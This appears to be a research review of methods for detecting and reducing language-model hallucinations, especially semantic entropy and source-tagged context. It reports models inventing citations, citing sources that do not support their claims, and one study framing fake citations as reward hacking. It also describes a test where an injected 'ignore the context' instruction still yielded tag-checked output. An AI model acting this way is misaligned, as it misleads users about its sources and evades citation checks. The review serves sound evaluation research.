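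On tasks chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the best result of any model tested.

Part of the gain may have come from the citations themselves. A model without search has to cite references from memory, and an invented reference counts as a hallucination even if the claim is true. With search, the model can cite a page it has just found. Content errors were harder to reduce. Fan and colleagues found that models often cited a suitable source but added details that were not in it. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the questions as time-sensitive, although the paper states that the answers should not change over time.

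The rate covers only the claims a model makes, so an answer with fewer claims can have a lower rate without being more useful. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was correct and 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim.

### Finding the errors that remain

Some errors remain after context is added, and the evidence on whether entropy can find them is mixed. The strongest result is from *Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that answers from retrieved passages when entropy is low and otherwise gives the whole document collection to a second model. In 2,000 answers about financial filings, token entropy averaged over the first 30 tokens of the answer had a correlation of 0.85 with hallucination. The sources supported 94% of answers with entropy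 below 0.6 nats, and 72% of answers above 1.8 nats were hallucinations.

There are two reasons not to expect such a close relationship elsewhere. First, the test questions included misleading passages that the researchers had designed to trigger high entropy. Second, a correlation of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with hallucination rates of 6% and 72% if each answer was marked only as a hallucination or not. Even if every answer belonged to one of those two extreme groups, and the rate was uniform within each, the correlation over individual answers could not exceed about 0.69. The published figure may describe averages over groups of answers, which smooth out individual variation, or a graded score for each answer.

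Olufadewa and colleagues inspected 100 of the high-entropy failures and attributed 67 to a top-ranked passage that was on the right subject but factually contradictory. So false passages don't always make a model confident. But because the researchers inspected only high-entropy failures, we can't tell from this count how many false passages led to confident errors.

Other studies found weaker relationships. In *L-RAG* (2026), a system that retrieves more text only when entropy is high, mean entropy was 1.72 nats for right answers and 2.20 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped. *INTRYGUE* (2026) took the highest token entropy in each response and found that it barely separated hallucinated responses from those that the source supported. One surprising word can determine that score, even if only the phrasing is unusual. All three studies used token entropy, so none directly tests semantic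 entropy.

For semantic entropy itself, Soudani and colleagues provide a direct test. With Llama 2 and passages from Contriever, the AUROC was 0.67 on NQ-Open, 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on PopQA. They improved these figures by checking the answer against the passage and rescaling the entropy:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{adj}} = (1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2) \times \text{SE}$$

Here $E$ is how closely the answers with and without the passage agree, $R_1$ is how well the passage supports the old answer, and $R_2$ is how well it supports the new one. All three range from 0 to 1. If the passage changes the answer and fully supports only the new one, the entropy is multiplied by 0.30. If it fully supports only the old one, the multiplier is 1.15. This adjustment raised the AUROC to 0.76, 0.80 and 0.72, but it assumes that the passage is true. If a false passage led the model to a wrong answer,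 the adjustment would make that answer look safer.

*SEReDeEP* applies entropy probes inside the model instead. It uses the predicted entropy at different points in the network to estimate how much an answer draws on the retrieved text and how much on the model's stored knowledge. On two collections of retrieval-based answers, RAGTruth and HalluRAG, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 for three models with roughly 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for an ordinary semantic entropy probe. ReDeEP, an earlier method that separates the same two influences without using entropy, had already achieved most of that improvement. The gain over ReDeEP was at most 2.5 points.

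### Repeating an error in the search

Sampling more answers cannot reveal an error in the search if every answer depends on the same faulty results. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over the contexts $c$ that the system might retrieve:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

If the search nearly always returns the same context, only one term matters, so the samples show how much the model's answers vary given that context, but not whether another search would have led to a different answer.

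*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) calls this failure "retrieval-state lock-in". In one example, the model had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument at Abydos. The reference answer is Seti I, but the search settled on Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby. The model then answered "Ramesses II" all five times, giving a semantic entropy of zero. The same thing can happen when a search repeatedly finds nothing and the model relies on a mistaken memory.

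Julka compared search over a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, with ordinary text search on several sets of medical and general questions, with five answers per question. All five answers fell into one cluster for 42% of the errors with the knowledge graph and 59% with text search. These figures are upper limits on how often lock-in occurs, because a model can also repeat an error for reasons unrelated to the search, and five samples can easily miss a rarer answer.

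Checking the retrieved evidence found many of the errors that checking whether answers agreed had missed. Julka tried a rule that accepts an answer only if the samples agree, the passages support it and the search looks sound. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But the rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, so out of every 1,000 it would withhold more than 600 that were right.

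### Examples instead of passages

Context can also consist of examples of the task with correct answers. A model can learn a task from these examples without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples seldom contain the fact needed to answer a question. They mainly show what kind of answer the user wants, so they reduce different errors than a passage does.

In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B four news snippets labelled Sports, Science, World and Business, followed by an unlabelled one about British canoeists. The model gave the correct label, Sports, in 18 of 24 samples. The six wrong answers, none of which was among the four labels, were "Olympics" three times and "Other", "Athletics" and "Entertainment" once each. If each label counts as a separate meaning, the semantic entropy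 is 0.87 nats, although "Olympics" may describe the story accurately. More examples could make it clearer that only four labels are allowed, and so remove both the errors and the entropy without giving the model any new information about canoeing.

Jesson and colleagues developed a way to estimate the error rate without knowing the correct answers. They assume that a hidden rule connects each input to its answer, and they count an answer as a hallucination if it is improbable under that rule. Since nobody can observe the rule directly, they use the model to simulate having more evidence about it:

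1. The model continues the list of examples by inventing new inputs and answers.
2. The software uses the longer list to work out which answers to the original question are probable.
3. The model answers the question again using only the original examples, and the software counts how many answers fall outside the probable set.

Repeating this with different invented examples gives an average, called the posterior hallucination rate. If the original examples leave the rule unclear, the invented ones will follow different rules on different runs, and more of the answers will count as hallucinations.

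The researchers first tested the method on artificial numerical problems where they knew the rule. Both the true rate and the estimate fell as the number of examples grew. The estimate tended to be too low, especially with many examples.

They then gave Llama 2 7B between 2 and 32 examples of six language tasks. The estimate closely followed the actual error rate on three tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews, separating subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news. It did not on the other three, which involved recognising whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another, and where the model did little better than guessing. Examples can show a model which task to perform but may not enable it to perform that task. When they don't, the model's own predictions are a poor guide to how often it will be wrong.

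## What tagging the context adds

The effect of a tag is visible only when an experimenter keeps the text the same and changes the tag. Few studies of hallucination do this, and "tag" can mean several different things:

| Kind of tag | Example | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Source number on a sentence | "(source 3626)" after a sentence | The model can copy the number into its answer, and software can check it |
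| Delimiter around a document | "Document [1]", or XML, a notation that puts a named marker before and after a piece of text | The model can tell where one text ends and the next begins |
| Label of origin or reliability | the name of a newspaper or government agency | The model can weigh conflicting texts against each other |
| Tag seen in training | a web address attached to each training document | The model can learn how texts from different sources differ |

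The experiment closest to the claim about tagged context used source numbers.

### The 2023 experiment

In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) asked seven OpenAI models, from curie-instruct-beta to GPT-4, questions on seven subjects. For six subjects, including France, chess and the solar system, the context was a summary of a Wikipedia article. The context for the seventh came from Feldman's book on computational sociology, which was published in May 2023, too late for the models to have trained on it. A program added a tag with a unique four-digit number, such as "(source 3626)", after every sentence of the context.

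The experiment used 1,715 prompts without context, 245 with a context that matched the question, and 1,470 with a context on another subject, such as a text about continents for a chess question. These totals correspond to 35 questions, each paired with all seven contexts for all seven models. The questions ended with a request for details and sources.

Feldman and colleagues wanted a sign of hallucination that software could check, so they collected the web addresses in the answers. An address counted as good if the server returned status code 200 (success) within two seconds, and as bad otherwise.

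| | Without context | With tagged context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,715 | 1,715 |
| Web addresses in the answers | 2,445 | 48 |
| Good addresses | 840 | 12 |
| Bad addresses | 1,605 | 36 |
| Share of addresses that were bad | 66% | 75% |

When the context matched the question, 244 of 245 answers cited at least one of the supplied tags. The exception came from davinci-instruct-beta, which had only one sentence of context for a question about how continents form and break up. When the context did not match, the models mostly pointed out the mismatch.

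### What the headline figure measures

Feldman and colleagues report that tagged context reduced erroneous output by about 99.88% (the abstract says 98.88%, probably a misprint). They compare the 1,605 bad addresses without context with "two such cases" with it. But 36 bad addresses remained with context, so the number of bad addresses fell by 97.8%.

The "two such cases" appear to be the two anomalies in the tag check, and neither is an invented address. One is the answer about continents that cited no tag. The other came from GPT-4, which was given the text about continents and asked how a queen moves in chess. It replied that the text did not contain this information, then listed 16 of the text's tags. The tags were unnecessary, but the reply is an abstention and should not count as a hallucination.

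The 97.8% drop comes entirely from the models giving fewer addresses. If the share of bad addresses had stayed at 66%, about 32 of the 48 addresses would have been bad, instead of 36. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the rise to 75% does not show that context made the remaining addresses worse, though there is no sign that it made them better.

Much of the drop in web addresses probably comes from the model declining to answer. The context was on the wrong subject in 86% of the prompts that included context, and a reply that only points this out contains no web address. It also leaves the question unanswered, even when the model could have answered it from memory. Such replies can have a semantic entropy of zero, so they could also look like an improvement in a test based on entropy.

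The 2023 experiment cannot isolate the effect of the tags, because none of its prompts included untagged context. Kossen and colleagues found with TriviaQA that untagged passages can greatly reduce errors. The whole benefit in the 2023 experiment might therefore have come from the text, and the tags might even have reduced it.

Web addresses are also an imperfect sign of hallucination. A real page can move or load slowly, and a working address can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Feldman and colleagues checked other kinds of reference by hand for two models. GPT-4-0314 gave 117, many as vague as "Wikipedia". Only 30 were specific enough to check, and 17 of those were real. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were true, so a false statement without an address had no effect on the results.

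The request for sources may have made the starting point worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in chat-trained models than in untuned models. With three more models, the difference was 41.5 points. Longer answers do not fully explain this, because asking for citations raised the rate by 12.6 to 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer did, depending on the version of the analysis.

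Feldman and colleagues' prompts without context asked for sources but supplied none, while the tagged contexts gave the models something real to cite. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models asked for sources invent fewer web addresses when the prompt contains some text with citable numbers. A fair test of the tags would make the same request with the same text but without the numbers. A model might then refer to "the context provided", without inventing anything.

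The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* nevertheless repeats the stronger claim. It lists tags among four kinds of prompt that reduce hallucination, and cites a study of tagged prompting as evidence that tagging can reduce it substantially.

### What a matching tag proves

Arbitrary numbers make invented tags easy to detect. If a context has 16 four-digit tags, a number the model invents will match one of them only about once in 560 attempts. A match is therefore strong evidence that the model copied the tag from the context, and software can automatically flag tags that don't match. The software can also remove all the tags before a user sees the answer, as Feldman and colleagues did.

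But a copied tag is weak evidence that the tagged sentence supports the claim. Feldman and colleagues showed this by adding an instruction to ignore the context and write a short poem about kittens. The context had nothing to do with kittens, but the models reliably ended each line with a supplied tag, so every line would have passed the tag check.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in ordinary research reports. They gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, then tested each citation in three ways: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgements. These are the results for five of the models:

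| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's claims failed the check for support, even though every link worked. By the test used in 2023, its citations would be almost perfect. Some of the failures may come from the method. When a citation appeared at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

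Models supported a smaller share of their claims when they searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked, and more than 92% of pages were still relevant. The researchers think the models confused facts from different sources as the amount of text grew. Numbering the sentences might help, but the study did not test this.

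Other studies also found that citations are a poor guide to quality. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an earlier check of seven models, in which 50 to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the models that cited sources most often were not reliably more accurate or better grounded in what they retrieved.

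### How a model decides to cite

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used the source to produce the claim. A citation can be correct but unfaithful. For example, a model might generate the claim that Kampala is the capital of Uganda from its training, then cite a passage that happens to confirm it.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B cites documents. They gave the model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and told it to add "[1]" only when it used the document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones changed the model's tendency to cite.

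The decision depended heavily on matching names. If "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, an early part of the network in effect marked the second mention as connected to the document, and later parts used that mark. The internal values at the answer were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run partly in parallel with answering, so a "[1]" doesn't prove the answer came from the document.

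Adjusting parts of the model also changed how often it cited, even with the same prompt. Strengthening the parts relevant to citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening other parts by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The share of answers with citations can therefore change a great deal while the share of correct answers stays about the same. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and mostly from short factual questions.

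*OmniTrace* (2026) tested faithfulness by hiding parts of the input. When Qwen2.5-Omni answered questions about documents, hiding parts chosen by a tracing method had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of parts the model had cited. For audio, the ratio was 3.1. Of the 120 audio responses that cited a time span, 32 copied the example in the instructions, so their tags looked valid but had no connection to the answer.

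### The same text with and without tags

*Tagging-Augmented Generation* by Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) comes closest to a controlled test of tagged context. Its tags name categories of content, such as food or people, instead of sources. The paper uses NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a relevant sentence in a long, unrelated text. The hidden sentence might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no keywords, so answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

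The researchers compared the plain text with three alternatives. The first added definitions of the tag categories to the instructions but left the text untagged. The other two added such definitions and also tagged the text, one using spaCy, a general program that recognises names, dates and similar items, and the other using categories based on the benchmark's own keywords. The table shows the percentage of right answers for texts of 250 and 32,000 tokens.

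| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 250 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 250 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 81.2 | 32.7 | 94.7 | 45.6 |
| Definitions only | 91.3 | 36.5 | 97.1 | 49.9 |
| Definitions and spaCy tags | 88.8 | 34.6 | 95.1 | 47.9 |
| Definitions and keyword-based tags | 87.5 | 38.5 | 95.2 | 52.4 |

Adding the keyword-based tags and their definitions to the plain text raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the long text by 6.8 points. The definitions alone raised it by 4.4 points, and the tags added the other 2.5 (the figures are rounded). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the tags to the definitions raised the score by about two points. On the short text, both kinds of tag did worse than the definitions alone, as did the spaCy tags on the long text.

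Even the gain of two to three points is hard to attribute to the tags. The prompts with tagged text also included an instruction to look out for the tagged sections because they were more likely to contain the answer, while the untagged prompts had no such instruction. The best-performing categories also came from the keywords that define the hidden sentences, so they pointed towards the answer in a way that a real user could seldom arrange. NoLiMa has only 58 pairs of a question and a hidden sentence, which it reuses at 26 positions in the text, so the scores are less certain than the number of prompts suggests.

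Pal and colleagues also used spaCy tags on 1,035 multiple-choice questions about novels. Compared with definitions alone, the tags raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on questions about details from 74.8% to 79.0%, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 82.7% to 81.3%. On the other questions, the differences were at most 1.5 percentage points. Tags seem most likely to help when the text is very long and what to tag is known in advance.

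### Marking where documents begin and end

A delimiter could prevent a model from mixing up two documents, though it doesn't indicate which one to believe. *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B one true and one fictitious document for each question and compared two layouts. The flat layout labeled the parts of each document "Filename:" and "Information:", and the other put the same content in nested XML tags.

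GPT-4o judged 77.0% of answers right with the flat layout and 78.8% with the XML layout. The test set had about 165 questions, so the difference is three answers and could easily be chance. Both layouts labelled the documents, so the experiment compared two styles of tag and did not test tags against no tags.

Studies of other tasks also found small differences between formats. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read, and the average difference in rank correlation between prompts with XML tags and prompts in prose was 0.008. *PromptPack* (2026) replaced XML with a numbered list in a system that labels items for online recommendations. The stronger models' accuracy did not depend on the XML. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, scored an AUROC of 0.609 with either format in the basic set-up, but 0.654 with XML and 0.580 without it when the system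 combined several passes over the data.

The best format also depends on the model, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) reports that XML had a significant positive effect for Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a negative one for Llama 3 and Mistral, and no significant effect for four other models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes guidance on reducing hallucinations with examples that wrap documents in tags. Its other advice includes letting the model admit ignorance and having it find a supporting quote for each claim. The guidance includes no measurements, so it is not evidence that the tags themselves reduce errors.

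Delimiters can have large effects in artificial tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B look up a word in a list of examples and return the matching value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on which character separated the examples. With a line break, the model's attention mechanism, which weighs different parts of the input, gave more weight to the right entry. This shows that a poor separator can ruin performance, but not that adding tags to text with clear paragraph breaks will improve it.

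*Think in Sentences* (2026) tested something closer to source numbers by putting a delimiter at the end of each sentence. The delimiters received much more attention than other tokens, including ordinary punctuation, and the paper attributes better performance to them. But it also reports that they do more than help a model retrieve stored facts, and it measured attention on grade-school mathematics problems. The delimiters may therefore help a model reason through a problem rather than avoid unsupported claims about a passage.

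Marking boundaries could also make a model more likely to overlook documents in the middle of a set. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that models paid most attention to the first and last documents and neglected those in between. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed markers such as "Document [1]", along with punctuation and capital letters. They attribute the pattern to the model recognising the documents as a set with edges. However, because they removed several features at once, the markers may have contributed little to the pattern.

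### Using a number to direct the model

Document numbers also let a user or another program refer to a particular text. In *Attention Instruction*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of three or nine documents, only one of which contained the answer. They added an instruction with the location of the answer and a request to rely mainly on that part.

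Instructions that described the answer's position in words, such as "the midsection", had little effect, whether or not the documents were numbered. Giving the number of the document that contained the answer worked better, raising Llama 2's accuracy by 4 to 10%, but giving the wrong number lowered it by as much as 25%. The numbers helped because the instruction referred to them, and the benefit depended on someone already knowing which document had the answer.

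Suppose a search system supplied the number, and the right number raised a model's accuracy by 7 points while a wrong one lowered it by 25. The system would have to choose the right document just over 78% of the time to break even. Wrong numbers could also produce confident errors, because every sample would be generated from the same bad instruction.

Tagging the instructions themselves can make answers worse. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, describe a system that writes responses to public tenders. They converted the notes that guide each response from prose to nested XML without changing the content. A judging model found that 23 of 31 answers properly addressed the question before the change, but only 15 of 31 did afterwards. More of the answers opened by restating what the customer required, perhaps because the XML put the customer's name in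 a prominent tag at the top. The size of the effect is uncertain because each version had only 31 answers, all for one tender, but the result shows that markup can change what a model writes about as well as what it can find.

### Labels of origin

A label can help a model choose between conflicting texts if the model knows which kinds of source are reliable. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for the same person. The models saw each pair with and without labels that attributed the two versions to invented sources. The measure was the change in the probability of one answer, A:

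$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{labelled tables}) - P(A \mid \text{unlabelled tables})$$

Only the label differs, so this is a proper test of a tag. All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

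The researchers made both versions of each fact equally plausible, so neither was the right answer. The experiment shows that labels influence a model, but not that they make it more accurate. Preferring the more trusted source would cause an error if the less trusted one was right. Models could also switch to the less credible source's version when the prompt repeated it. This matters for web search, where many pages may copy the same mistake.

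A label can lower or raise entropy, depending on which version the model already favoured. When Schuster and colleagues let the models decline to choose, labels had no consistent effect on how likely they were to decline either. The average probability of declining rose from 46% to 56% for Qwen2.5 14B but fell from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5 32B. Several smaller models almost never declined, with or without labels, although they had no basis for choosing between the conflicting versions.

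If nobody has labelled the documents, a model can try to rate them itself. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA questions. The model's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The ratings may have added little because the model based them on documents it already had.

### Tags seen in training

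A tag in a prompt has only the meaning that the model has learned for it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how well models judge the reliability of sources, found that current models struggled to do so. One suggested reason is that developers usually train models on text without information about its origin, so the models have to infer the kind of source from the text's style.

Adding tags during training could change this. Without tags, a model learns a mixture of what different sources say. If $s$ is the source, the probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ is

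$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

A model trained with source tags can learn each $P(y \mid x, s)$ separately, and a user can then select one by putting its tag in the prompt. Suppose medical journals give the right answer to a question 95% of the time, forums give it 40% of the time, and both otherwise give the same wrong answer. If the two sources are equally common, their mixture gives the right answer 67.5% of the time, with an entropy of 0.63 nats. The journal tag would raise accuracy to 95% and lower entropy to 0.20 nats, without adding any passage to the prompt. The forum tag would instead lower accuracy to 40% and raise entropy to 0.67 nats.

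Whether this works in large models is less clear. Keskar et al. (2019), Khalifa et al. (2024) and Gao et al. (2025) trained models with web domains or document identifiers, but *The SMeL Test* describes these models as small proofs of concept without modern chat training. It predicts that larger models trained this way would judge sources better.

In 2020, Katja Filippova proposed a more direct tag, which marks how far each training example's text goes beyond its source. The user then requests the lowest level when generating new text. The tag targets content that the source doesn't support, so text that follows a false source exactly should still get the lowest level.

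Lee and colleagues' experiment is also a small test of tags seen in training. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on examples in the flat layout and another on the same examples in XML, teaching both to answer from the true document and ignore the fictitious one. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2% with the flat layout and from 78.8% to 97.0% with XML. The two fine-tuned models differed by only two correct answers, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training examples rather than the choice of tags. The models may also have learned to recognise how the fictitious documents were written, in which case the gain might not carry over to mistakes in real search results.

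### Entropy with and without tags

No published study appears to have measured semantic entropy on the same passages with and without tags. The 2023 experiment had only one answer per question from each model with matching contexts, so it could not have measured semantic entropy there. Judging by the totals, each model answered each question seven times without context, which would be enough for a rough estimate, but there would be no estimate with context to compare it with. Pal and colleagues set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's temperature to 0, which leaves little variation to measure.

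Yu and colleagues come closest, because they ran their system repeatedly on the same spreadsheet to find the cells that needed an answer. The original method found 404, 280 and 340 cells in three runs. A new version, which used a marked-up form of the document, found 310 every time. But the new version also worked out the layout of each sheet first, checked it with a second call to the model, and combined two sets of results. Any of these changes could explain the greater consistency. The matching counts also don't prove that 310 was correct.

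Tags could raise the measured entropy even when the answers agree. If one answer is "Paris (source 3626)" and another is "Paris (source 1698)", an entailment judge might put them in separate clusters, although they name the same city. Ten such answers with ten different tags could have an entropy of 2.30 nats instead of 0. Removing the tags before clustering would prevent this.

Tags can distort the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities, even if they are removed from the answers' text. Suppose an answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, followed by a tag of four tokens that the model copies with a probability of 0.99 each. The length-normalised weight is 0.50 without the tag and 0.70 with it, because the tag's tokens raise the average. If only some answers include a tag, their meanings would get too much weight. The software would have to leave the tag's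 tokens out of the calculation, or use discrete semantic entropy, which counts answers instead of using their probabilities.

A useful test would also need to be large. Suppose adding tags corrects 6% of a model's answers but makes another 4% wrong, for a net gain of 2 percentage points, about as much as the best tags gained in Pal and colleagues' long texts. A test would need about 2,000 questions, each asked with and without tags, to detect that gain 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, whereas Lee and colleagues had 165 questions.
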